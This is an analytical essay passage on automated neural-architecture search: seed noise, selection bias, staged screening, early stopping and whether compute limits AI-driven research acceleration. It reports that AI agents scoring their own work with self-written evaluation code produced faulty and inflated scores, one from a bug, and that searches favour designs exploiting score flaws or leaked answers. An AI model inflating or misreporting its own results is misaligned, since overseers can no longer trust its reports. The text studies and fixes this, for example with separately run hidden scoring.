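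If the loss has noise of 0.005, which is typical for small models, the candidate that wins by luck would appear 0.017 better. On the Transformer curve fitted by Gundlach and colleagues, at a reducible loss of 2, that would look like a compute-equivalent gain of nearly 1.10. Several of Primer's measured gains over Transformer++ were barely larger, but So and colleagues had retested Primer in fresh runs, which removes this selection bias.

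When designs do differ, part of a winner's lead is real. If both the true differences and the noise follow bell curves, then

expected true gain = observed gain × true variance / (true variance + noise variance)

True variance measures how much the candidates really differ, and noise variance measures how much repeat runs of one candidate differ. The gain here is relative to the average candidate. If the average candidate is worse than the baseline, as it often is, the winner's estimate should shrink towards that lower average.

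For example, if the true differences between designs have a standard deviation of 0.003 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.005, the fraction of the winner's apparent advantage that is real is 0.003²/(0.003² + 0.005²), or about 0.26. The winner of 1,773 single runs would look about 0.020 better than average but really be about 0.005 better. The best design in the pool would be about 0.010 better, so the search would miss half of the available improvement because of noise.

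Repeating runs reduces the noise but leaves fewer runs for new designs. In this example the exchange is worth making.

| Designs tested | Runs per design | Expected true gain of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 1,773 | 1 | 0.0052 |
| 443 | 4 | 0.0069 |
| 111 | 16 | 0.0070 |

When the true differences between designs are larger, testing more designs once works better than testing fewer repeatedly. If the standard deviation of those differences were 0.02, testing 1,773 designs once would beat testing 443 designs four times each. A search in a broad space should therefore start with single runs and repeat more as its candidates become more alike. Candidates in narrow spaces are alike from the start, which is one reason random sampling did so well in the older cell spaces.

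### How much repeat runs differ

Researchers have measured how much results vary between random seeds in several settings close to those that searches use.

| Model | Measure | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 223M parameters, Fedus and colleagues | Loss, five runs | 0.005 |
| 124M parameters, *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* | Loss, two pilot experiments | 0.006 and 0.009 |
| 1.2B parameters, Zhao, Lu and colleagues | Average accuracy on 12 benchmarks, three runs | 0.21 points |

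Fixing the seed doesn't remove the variation. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (Zhao, Li and colleagues) found that runs with the same seed on different machines of a shared cluster differed by 0.01 to 0.02 partway through training. Scores on single benchmarks vary much more than the average does. When Zhao, Lu and colleagues retrained their baseline on another type of chip, the average changed by only 0.01 points, but individual benchmarks changed by up to 2.5.

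The number of runs needed grows with the square of the noise. To detect a true difference δ when single runs have a standard deviation σ, each design needs about

n = 16·(σ/δ)²

runs. This gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference and a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is none. If the search compares 1,773 designs and wants a 5% chance of even one false alarm, the 16 rises to about 51. The table assumes σ = 0.005 and converts loss to compute at a reducible loss of 2, as before.

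| Difference in loss | Compute saved | Runs per design, one comparison | Runs per design, 1,773 comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | about 5% | 4 | 13 |
| 0.005 | about 3% | 16 | 51 |
| 0.0025 | about 1% | 64 | about 200 |

A recent NanoGPT speedrun record achieves a saving of roughly 1%. An agent that keeps every change that scores slightly better in one run will therefore collect many changes that do nothing.

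Small numbers of repeats also give a poor estimate of the noise. With three runs, the true standard deviation could plausibly be half the measured one or six times as large. This matters for Softpick, the other change that survived the correction by Zhao, Lu and colleagues. Softpick sets small attention weights to exactly zero, and it gained 0.9 points. Three repeats gave almost the same average as the first run, which is good evidence that the gain wasn't luck. A test that allows for the uncertain noise gives a p-value of 0.0053, but multiplying it by the 19 comparisons gives 0.10, above the usual 0.05 threshold. I still think Softpick is probably a real improvement at that size, but the evidence is weaker than "survived the correction" suggests.

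### Hidden and fixed evaluation

How a search scores its candidates can matter as much as how many it tries. The AIRA2 agents on Kaggle competitions offer the clearest measurement, though it concerns general machine-learning tasks and not architecture. Hambardzumyan and colleagues compared two ways of scoring. In the older way, each agent divided the data into training and validation parts as it liked, wrote its own evaluation code and reported its own score. In the new way, the system split the labelled data once, before the search began:

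- 80% for training, which the agents could see
- 10% for scoring candidates during the search, with the answers hidden
- 10% for choosing the final solution, which played no part in the search

A separate program did all the scoring, and the agents saw only the resulting number. According to the paper's text, this raised performance by 13.0 percentile points after 24 hours and 18.4 after 72, compared with self-reported scores. The main results table implies gains of 15.0 and 19.7. In the table, performance with separate scoring rose from 71.8 points at 24 hours to 76.0 at 72, while performance with self-reported scores stopped improving after the first day, going from 56.8 to 56.3.

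Researchers had blamed this kind of stagnation on overfitting, in which a long search gradually fits the quirks of its validation data. Hambardzumyan and colleagues argue that noise caused most of it. Test results kept improving as the search went on, even when the final solution was chosen by the same 10% used for scoring, whereas overfitting to that 10% should have made the results worse. Choosing by the untouched 10% instead made little difference.

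Noise explains the earlier decline because each candidate had its own random split. Some splits are easier than others, so a mediocre solution with an easy split could beat a good solution with a hard one. A shared split's difficulty affects every candidate, so most of the effect cancels when the system compares two solutions. The damage from noise also builds up, because once a lucky solution holds the top score, the search rejects real improvements that fail to beat it and keeps modifying the wrong parent. The evolutionary search behind AmoebaNet limited this by removing the oldest designs.

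The experiment changed several things at once, including the splits, the hidden answers and who ran the evaluation code, so the whole gain can't be credited to lower noise. Some of the gain came from preventing faulty scores. In one case, a bug in an agent's evaluation code produced a perfect validation score regardless of the data, which ended useful progress in that run. Hambardzumyan and colleagues expect that true overfitting could still become a problem when agents have more compute.

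### Flawed scores and leaked answers

A search favors whatever raises the score, including designs that exploit mistakes in how people defined it. A network may gain access to the token it is meant to predict, test questions may turn up in the training text, or a recipe may suit only one target value, as with the NanoGPT speedrun changes that the maintainer rejected. This can happen without any agent intending it. If one candidate in a thousand contains a bug that inflates its score, a search of several thousand will probably find one and rank it first. A longer search makes this more likely, and as the real designs get better, it becomes harder for a real improvement to outrank an error.

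Automatic filters can catch the crudest cases, but they may also remove the most important discoveries. ASI-Arch, for instance, discarded any design whose loss was more than 10% below the baseline's. In the curves fitted by Gundlach and colleagues, an LSTM has a loss of 4.78 at 10¹⁷ FLOP and a modern Transformer has a loss of 4.16, which is 13% lower. A search that started from the LSTM and used the same filter would therefore have discarded the Transformer. It would be better for a person to inspect such results, and there should be few enough of them to make this practical.

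Loss can also be a poor guide to benchmark accuracy even when it is measured without error. Zhao, Lu and colleagues tested sigmoid attention, in which the attention weights no longer have to add up to one. Its loss was only 2.4% above the baseline's, but its average benchmark accuracy was 16 points lower. SSMax, another change to the attention weights, raised loss by 3.0% and lowered accuracy by 6 points. Loss tracked accuracy much more closely for changes to other parts of the network. Running benchmarks as well as measuring loss is therefore especially important in searches that alter attention, as all the linear attention searches do.

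### Staged screening, repeats and held-out tests

The usual remedy is to test many designs with little compute each, then use more on the few that do well. Suppose a search trains 1,000 designs with 10¹⁷ FLOP each, the best 50 with 2·10¹⁸ each, and the best five with 2·10¹⁹ each. Each stage uses 10²⁰ FLOP, so the whole search uses 3·10²⁰. Training all 1,000 designs with 2·10¹⁹ FLOP each would take about 67 times as much compute.

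A search that makes this saving risks discarding designs like Y in the worked example at the first stage. It can reduce the risk by training some of the early losers at a second size and keeping those that improve unusually fast. It could also lower the first cutoff, because small runs are better for identifying bad designs than for ranking good ones. Either change reduces the saving, and neither helps with a design whose advantage appears only at sizes above the largest one tested.

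Checking that a design still trains at a larger size can take much less compute than a full run. When Zhao, Lu and colleagues tested changes at 3 billion parameters, training failed for three of them, after about 8%, 13% and 42% of the planned steps. Runs stopped at 15% would have caught two of these failures. HybridNorm showed little sign of trouble before it failed, so extrapolating from an even shorter run would not have been a safe substitute.

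Repeats take so much compute that even well-funded researchers skip them. Zhao, Lu and colleagues repeated only the baseline and two of the modifications at 1.2 billion parameters. They did not have the budget to give the other four apparent improvements three seeds each, which would have taken eight more runs of about 16 hours on eight accelerators, or roughly 1,000 accelerator-hours. For a search, the sensible compromise is to repeat the baseline and the finalists. The finalists' first scores should not count towards the new average, because the finalists were selected on them.

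Held-out tests use up data instead of compute. AIRA2 set aside 20% of its labelled examples to get a reliable score and still did better. The final test also has to stay out of the search, because each time researchers look at its results and then change the design, it becomes a little more like the data they searched on. The ASI-Arch finalists had much smaller gains on new benchmarks than on familiar ones, which shows why the last comparison should use tests that played no part in development.

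### Stopping runs early

A search can also save compute by abandoning poor runs before they finish. The simplest rule trains every candidate for a while and continues only the current leaders. If a group has n runs, and the search stops all but m of them after 20% of training, the cost as a share of training everything is

0.2 + 0.8·m/n

Zhao, Li and colleagues asked whether language models could choose the survivors better. Their benchmark, Tea Leaves, has 682 real training runs. A forecaster gets the first 20% of a run's curve, the run's settings, a description and parts of the code, and predicts the rest of the curve. On pretraining runs, Claude Opus 5 had a skill score of 0.70 (0 again means no better than repeating the last value). GPT-5.6 Sol had 0.66, the same as the best curve-fitting program, which used only the curve.

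In a pilot study, the researchers replayed ten finished sets of pretraining runs and let GPT-5.6 Sol choose one run per set to continue. On average, the gap between the chosen run's final loss and the best in its set was within 1% of the set's range. A rule that keeps the runs currently in the lead could match this only by continuing more runs. The often quoted savings of 33.5% and 42.6% are both measured against that rule and come from two collections of runs.

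| Collection | Share of full cost, keeping current leaders | Share of full cost, GPT-5.6 Sol's choice | Saving from the forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marin (6 sets, 63 runs) | 44.1% | 29.3% | 33.5% |
| DCLM (4 sets, 22 runs) | 63.1% | 36.2% | 42.6% |

Keeping the leaders already saves 56% and 37% compared with training everything, so more than half of the total saving needs no forecast. A gradual version of this simple rule does better. Keeping half of the runs at 20% of training, a quarter at 35% and one at 50% would take about 38% as much training as finishing every run on the Marin sets. In the replay on pretraining and fine-tuning runs, the final loss of the run it selected was at most 0.0068 above the best, a gap about the size of ordinary seed noise.

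The advantage of the forecasts is also uncertain. It comes from ten sets of old runs, and no forecaster was significantly better on any collection than the simple rule of keeping the leaders. Claude Opus 5 predicted the Marin curves more accurately than GPT-5.6 Sol but chose worse runs, because an accurate forecast of every curve can still put the top two in the wrong order. On fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, the forecasts did not improve on the simple rule.

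Crossing curves are also a problem for early stopping, because a run that starts slowly can finish ahead. Zhao, Li and colleagues created such cases with a 124-million-parameter model. In one group of runs they froze part of the network early and released it after the 20% mark, and in another they froze it only after that mark. The first group was behind at 20% and ahead at the end. Both language models chose the wrong run in all 18 pairs when shown only the curves, but chose the right one in all 18 when also given a sentence describing the later change.

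A good description can therefore save a design that the early results would eliminate, at least when the effect is large and familiar. In the pairs used for the main test, the changes altered the final loss by about 0.10 to 0.21, at least ten times the noise between seeds. Most architectural changes have far smaller effects, and the most valuable ones would be unfamiliar. Zhao, Li and colleagues have not tested forecasts for small or unfamiliar changes.

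## How many experiments a compute budget buys, and whether compute caps the pace

Staged tests and early stopping let a search try more designs with the same compute, but the number it can try still depends largely on the size of each training run. Whether compute also limits the pace of discovery depends on how well additional or more skilled researchers can make up for a shortage of compute.

### The compute behind one search

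By the 6 × parameters × tokens rule, each design in ASI-Arch's exploration stage (20 million parameters, one billion tokens) took

6 × (2·10⁷) × 10⁹ = 1.2·10¹⁷ FLOP

Each of the five finalists had 1.3 billion parameters and trained on 15 billion tokens, which takes about 1.2·10²⁰ FLOP, as much as 975 exploration runs. All 1,773 exploration runs together used about 2.1·10²⁰ FLOP, so training the finalists took nearly three times as much compute as the search that produced them.

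Training commercial models takes far more compute. A common outside estimate for GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, is 2·10²⁵ FLOP, enough for over 90,000 exploration stages, or more than 160 million small designs.

FLOP counts understate how much GPU time small experiments take. Xu and colleagues report about 10,000 GPU-hours for exploration, or 5.6 per design. Averaged over those hours, the training arithmetic comes to about 6 trillion operations a second per GPU. An Nvidia A100, an older chip, can in principle do about 310 trillion, so training would have used only about 2% of its capacity. Small networks leave much of a GPU idle, and the hours may also include compiling code, benchmark tests and failed runs. At about $3 per GPU-hour, the price implied by Karpathy's nanochat figures, the exploration stage would still have cost only around $30,000.

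### Many small runs or a few large ones

The table shows how many runs of different sizes fit in 10²¹ FLOP, roughly what ASI-Arch's three stages used together. It also shows how good the best design would be if each design's quality were a random draw from a bell curve.

| Size of run | FLOP per run | Number of runs | Expected best, in standard deviations above the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20M parameters, 1B tokens | 1.2·10¹⁷ | 8,333 | 3.8 |
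| 340M parameters, 1B tokens | 2.0·10¹⁸ | 490 | 3.0 |
| 150M parameters, 15B tokens | 1.4·10¹⁹ | 74 | 2.4 |
| 1.3B parameters, 15B tokens | 1.2·10²⁰ | 8 | 1.4 |

The last column gives the winner's quality at the size tested. If results at that size have a correlation of ρ with results at full size, the winner's expected quality at full size is ρ times the figure in the table. The 8,333 small runs are therefore expected to produce a better winner than the eight large ones whenever their ρ is above 0.37, even if the large runs predict full-size results perfectly. To match 74 medium runs with a correlation of 0.8, the small runs would need a correlation of about 0.5.

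Small tests can therefore be the better use of compute even if they aren't very reliable. But running more of them doesn't help when the correlation is zero, and the correlations in the previous section ranged from below zero, for Transformer changes that all looked helpful, to about 0.9 for some other kinds of change.

### What past innovations cost

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates how much compute people used to develop successful ideas. Barnett, who works at MIRI, wanted to know whether governments could slow AI progress by restricting compute. He listed 36 innovations in pretraining, the main stage of training on text, that Meta used in Llama 3 or DeepSeek used in DeepSeek-V3. They include changes to architecture, data, training methods and the code that spreads training over many chips.

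For each innovation, Barnett estimated the compute used to train every model in the original paper, including ablations, and added up the estimates. He also recorded hardware capacity, the number of operations per second that the researchers' chips could perform. The table gives examples, with capacity in trillions of operations per second (TFLOP/s).

| Innovation | FLOP | Hardware capacity, TFLOP/s |
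|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding, a way to cut text into tokens | 9.0·10¹⁸ | 23 |
| Transformer | 4.0·10¹⁹ | 85 |
| AdamW optimiser | 1.8·10¹⁹ | no figure |
| RMSNorm, a simpler normalisation | 1.4·10²⁰ | 149 |
| FlashAttention, a faster way to compute attention | 6.2·10²⁰ | 2,540 |
| ZeRO, which divides a model's training state among GPUs | negligible | 50,000 |

ASI-Arch's exploration stage used about five times as much compute as the experiments in the Transformer paper, and the search that found Primer used about 50 times as much. If automated search mainly lacked compute, either budget should have been enough, at least by this measure, for an advance as large as the Transformer.

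Nine of the 36 innovations took almost no FLOP to develop. Most of these were faster ways to do the same mathematics, so developers could check the results without training a full model, though they often needed many GPUs for short tests.

Among the rest, compute per innovation grew by a factor of 2.53 a year (95% confidence interval 1.86 to 3.38), while hardware capacity grew by a factor of 2.14. Compute per dollar improved by a factor of only about 1.3 a year, so spending on each innovation roughly doubled annually. Innovations may have become harder to find, but researchers may also have used more compute because they had more. Barnett found that the compute used for an innovation rose with the hardware available.

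Barnett found that about half of the innovations would have fit under a limit equal to the compute used to train GPT-2, and about half under a limit of eight H100 GPUs. He concluded that such limits alone were unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that export controls on chips were unlikely to slow it in rival countries.

Eight H100s can support substantial research if the researcher can wait for results. At 40% of their rated speed, they could repeat all the training in the Transformer paper in about three and a half hours. The NanoGPT speedrun also uses eight H100s. If current trends continue, however, Barnett expects the median innovation of 2028 to use about 1,000 H100s and, among innovations that use a non-negligible amount of compute, about 10²⁴ FLOP. A compute limit that would have allowed half of the past innovations could therefore block most future ones.

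### Failed attempts and unequal innovations

Barnett's catalogue covers only published experiments on ideas that worked, but most research compute may go to ideas that fail. Counting only the exploration runs of ASI-Arch's five finalists would give 6·10¹⁷ FLOP for that stage, about 1/350 of the actual total. Human researchers probably have a higher success rate than ASI-Arch, but nobody knows how many failed ideas preceded each of the 36 papers.

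The catalogue also leaves out later work that confirmed an idea at scale and earlier work that the idea built on. Barnett therefore treats his figures as a lower bound on the compute people used. An innovation could require less than these figures, because researchers with less compute would run smaller tests and stop bad ones sooner.

Counting innovations has the same weakness as counting discoveries, because a small refinement counts as much as the Transformer. Half of the innovations could account for nearly all of the progress or very little of it. The Transformer would have fit easily within the hardware limit, since its inventors used about a hundredth of the capacity of eight H100s. But much of its advantage over the LSTM appeared only as models grew, so researchers under a strict limit would have had the idea but missed most of its benefit.

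The two models behind the catalogue are also open. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish many of their methods, and they can afford larger experiments. Developers also tend to credit their own work, and DeepSeek had developed five of the 17 innovations that Barnett lists for DeepSeek-V3.

### When labour can replace compute

Economists describe this problem with a production function, a formula for how much output a given set of inputs yields. Here the inputs are research compute K and labour L, which can be human or automated. With equal weight on both, research output is

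R = (½·K^((σ−1)/σ) + ½·L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input replaces the other. At σ = 1, the formula becomes √(K·L). The table shows how output changes as labour grows and compute stays fixed.

| σ | Ten times the labour | A hundred times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | no limit |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | no limit |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2 |
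| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Whether compute caps the pace depends on whether σ is above or below 1. At 0.5, a laboratory that gained a million automated researchers but no chips could at most double its research output, and a tenfold increase in labour would bring most of that gain. At 2, the same laboratory could keep speeding up as long as it could add researchers.

Faster research still has to overcome the growing difficulty of finding ideas. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, write the rate of improvement in algorithms as

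dA/dt = θ·A^φ·R^λ

where A is the quality of existing algorithms and θ is a constant. λ is below 1 if researchers working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work. φ measures how past progress affects new progress, and proportional improvements become harder to find when it is below 1.

Suppose AI systems can do all of a researcher's work, and better algorithms let a laboratory run more of them on the same chips. With σ above 1, algorithms improve explosively if φ + λ exceeds 1, which Whitfill and Wu consider possible. With σ below 1, φ alone must exceed 1. Ideas would then get easier to find so quickly that even a fixed number of human researchers would produce explosive improvement, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

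### Opposite answers from the same records

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Chips became much cheaper relative to salaries over that period. If compute can easily replace labour, a laboratory should respond by using far more compute per employee. From 27 yearly observations, they estimated σ at 2.58 (standard error 0.34), which makes compute and labour strong substitutes.

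They then assumed that researchers need experiments close to the size of the latest models. This version uses the number of such experiments a laboratory can run, which is its research compute divided by the compute of a frontier training run. The estimate of σ fell to −0.10 (standard error 0.18). A negative σ is impossible in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value at which extra labour adds nothing.

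A hypothetical example shows how the same history can produce both results. Suppose compute becomes ten times cheaper relative to salaries, and compute per researcher grows a hundredfold. Compute per researcher has grown by the square of the price change, so σ is 2. Now suppose frontier training runs have also become 200 times larger. A frontier-size experiment then costs 20 times as much relative to a salary, and each researcher can run half as many, so σ is about 0.23.

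It is hard to tell from the data which description is right. Whitfill and Wu had better data for the version that uses raw compute. But adding the size of training runs to the calculation reduced σ to about zero, when it should have left σ unchanged if raw compute were the right measure.

The data on research compute are especially weak. Whitfill and Wu assumed that every laboratory always used a third as much compute for research as for training, based on one press report about OpenAI in 2024. That assumption fixes the number of frontier-size experiments, so the second estimate could be badly wrong if the true ratio changed. The staff figures also include people who do no research, and many of the salaries come from job postings and similar sources.

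When Whitfill and Wu calculated compute prices differently, their first estimate dropped from 2.58 to 0.89, below the threshold, although they describe their checks as giving similar results throughout. Limiting the data to 2020 onwards gave 1.49, with a standard error of 0.67. The evidence that compute and labour are substitutes is therefore rather fragile, even for readers who accept the first version.

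In an earlier study, *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D*, Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson (2022) used published models instead of company records. They compared 136 image-recognition results with the compute behind each model and its authors' skill, estimated from their publications. They found a σ close to 1. Ten times the compute was associated with progress 1.4 to 1.5 times as fast, and an efficient laboratory would spend 29% to 44% of its research budget on compute. Their compute figures cover the models in the papers and, like Barnett's, leave out failed experiments.

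### Smaller experiments, better choices and cheaper training

One argument against a compute bottleneck is that experiments can be made smaller, but this would remove the bottleneck only if automated researchers kept finding ways to learn from ever smaller tests. If a test with a thousandth of the compute predicts the result of a frontier run, the compute for one frontier run is enough for a thousand tests. Whitfill and Wu point out, however, that a fixed factor of a thousand doesn't change σ. Every laboratory can run more experiments, but extra researchers still depend on them just as much.

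They could also choose experiments better. In the nanochat search described earlier, using a language model to predict which change would work best avoided a good part of the training runs. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham and colleagues, September 2026) reports that Anthropic's Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64% of the time in a test of research decisions, while the company's 2025 models did so 50% of the time.

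Choosing better among existing ideas can save only a limited number of runs. With perfect foresight about which ideas would succeed, ASI-Arch could have made its 105 discoveries with about one-seventeenth as many exploration runs, but further savings would have required better ideas.

Better training algorithms can also ease the compute limit if experiments stay the same size, because a laboratory can repeat last year's experiments with less compute. If researchers always need tests close to the frontier, the same algorithms make the frontier model more capable for its compute but don't increase the number of frontier-size experiments a laboratory can run.

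The opposing case therefore depends on how often researchers need large tests. The history of the Transformer suggests that the most valuable changes help more at larger scale, and the previous section showed that small runs can rank similar architectures poorly. But researchers developed the Transformer itself with very little compute. Large runs seem more necessary for measuring an architecture's value than for inventing it.

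Improvements also get harder to find as easy ideas run out. A laboratory can remove duplicate text from its training data or correct the balance between parameters and data only once. More research effort can compensate, but each improvement then takes more effort than the last.

Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help less with architecture than with tasks such as speeding up a finished model, because verifying an architecture takes a lot of resources. Progress on the easier tasks can't make up for slow progress on architecture indefinitely. Suppose two processes each account for half of a model's compute, and AI makes one of them ten times more efficient. Overall efficiency improves only 1.8-fold, and it can't more than double until somebody improves the other process. Training code can therefore improve quickly for a while even if architecture improves slowly.

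### Whether the feedback sustains itself

Better AI can speed up the research that produces the next AI. Cunningham and colleagues call an acceleration self-sustaining if it continues without any growth in human labour or compute. They multiply three quantities:

(return to research) × (extra research effort from better AI) × (extra capability from better algorithms)

If the product is above 1, each round of improvement makes the next one faster. If it is below 1, AI still speeds up research, but the effect fades unless people keep adding staff or chips.

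Cunningham and colleagues set the return to research at 1, because algorithms and research inputs have both grown about threefold a year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Each e-fold (2.7-fold) increase in effective compute raises the index by about 6.5 points. The product exceeds 1 if one extra point raises research effort by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%.

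They estimate the actual figure at about 9%. Staff at Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview made them four times as productive. The index rose by 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, when AI had no clearly proven benefit for engineers, and Claude Opus 4.8. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. Reaching the threshold would have required a nearly twelvefold gain.

Even 9% is probably too high. Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold figure very likely an overestimate, and technical workers surveyed by METR reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Labour is also only one input to research. If it accounts for a third of research spending and σ is 1, a fourfold increase in labour productivity raises research effort by a factor of 1.6, or about 3% per point.

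The threshold is also uncertain. If algorithmic progress is tenfold a year, Epoch AI's best guess, rather than threefold, the return to research rises to 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7%, below the 9% estimate. At Patel and Han's rate of 1.57-fold a year, the threshold is about 37%. The conclusion that feedback is too weak to sustain itself therefore depends on a rate that researchers have not established.

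Cunningham and colleagues also expect the effect of each point to grow, since recent models have helped researchers much more than early ones did. They do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

### Efficiency and capability

A single measure of AI progress can hide a bottleneck. If a model can do only half of a research project's tasks, running a million copies of it doesn't finish the project sooner. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, therefore separates two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much work it does on those tasks per unit of compute.

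In Tadepalli's model, acceleration sustains itself only if efficiency and capability both improve quickly. If only efficiency improves, the remaining human tasks limit the pace, and if only capability improves, a fixed stock of chips has to cover more and more tasks. Tadepalli calculates a return for each kind of progress, and both returns must be above 1.

The return for efficiency is its growth rate divided by that of research staff, with both rates measured on a logarithmic scale. Efficiency grew about 2.5-fold a year and staff about 2.4-fold, which gives a return of 1.07. The return for capability is 3.45, which Tadepalli derives from METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes with 50% success, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. He estimates that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the research work that still needs people, and he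 attributes 46% of the horizon's growth to software.

Both returns are uncertain, so Tadepalli drew the inputs at random from plausible ranges 200,000 times. Efficiency was sufficient in 56% of the draws, capability in 85%, and both in 49%. Tadepalli warns that 49% isn't the probability of an intelligence explosion, because it depends on ranges chosen to span the published estimates. Efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of the draws, which is the more robust result.

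The evidence also conflicts most on efficiency. Tadepalli combines four estimates, the lowest of which comes from Gundlach and colleagues. They found that training efficiency improved only 2.6-fold between 2012 and 2023, leaving out gains that depend on scale. That is about 9% a year, and would put the return near 0.1. Tadepalli's main estimate instead uses the falling cost of running AI models. This measure is closer to what the model needs, but the data come from a small set of open models over a short period.

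The model leaves out the compute needed for experiments. It uses chips only to run automated researchers, which never have to wait for a training run. Including experiment compute could only make a self-sustaining acceleration harder to achieve, and it could be the tightest limit on architecture research, where nearly every idea needs a training run. However, the model treats AI with better research judgment than any person as just another gain in efficiency, which may understate its effect.

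### What laboratories spend and measure

Compute isn't fixed in practice, and most of it goes to research. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent around $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024. Only about 10% of that went to the final training runs of released models. The rest covered scaling experiments, basic research, synthetic data and other work, so experiments took slightly less than 90%. Epoch AI based the split on reports of OpenAI's total spending and its own estimates of what each released model cost to train.

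At $3 per GPU-hour, the other $4.5 billion would pay for about 150,000 of ASI-Arch's exploration stages, so a large laboratory can't be short of compute for small architecture tests. If compute limits its research, the limit must come from large experiments or from the many other projects that need the same chips.

The split also conflicts with Whitfill and Wu's assumption that research compute is a third of training compute. In Epoch AI's figures, everything outside final runs cost nine times as much as those runs. Much of the gap probably comes from different definitions of research and training. A constant error wouldn't bias Whitfill and Wu's estimates of σ, but when the ratio is this uncertain for one year, there is little basis for assuming it stayed the same for eleven.

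Spending on compute is still rising fast. Epoch AI projected that OpenAI would spend about $9 billion on research and development compute in 2025. It also reports that the company has committed to about $50 billion of compute for all purposes in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. Agents compete with experiments for this compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite OpenAI's statement that the share of research compute used by its internal coding models grew 100-fold in six months. OpenAI presumably expects the agents' work to be worth the experiments it gives up.

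The most direct measure of automation so far is the R&D Automation Index, which Anthropic published in September 2026 in a post on measuring the pace of AI development. As Tadepalli describes it, the company divided its model research into 378 task categories, weighted each by the staff time spent on it, and rated how far AI had automated it. By this measure, Claude "led" 26% of the work in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised that work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings.

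Anthropic also reported in September that it had found no sustained twofold acceleration of progress. The two results are consistent. If the work that Claude leads took no staff time, the same people could do 1/(1 − 0.26), or about 1.35 times, as much. With compute fixed, equal weights and σ = 1, research output would rise by only 16%. For output to double, AI would have to do three-quarters of the work. With σ = 0.5, even complete automation could not more than double output.

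A laboratory could measure σ much more directly than outsiders can. Cunningham and colleagues propose randomly assigning research teams different amounts of labour and experimental compute, using AI agents as a cheaper substitute for extra staff. A laboratory could spend even less by asking its managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both.
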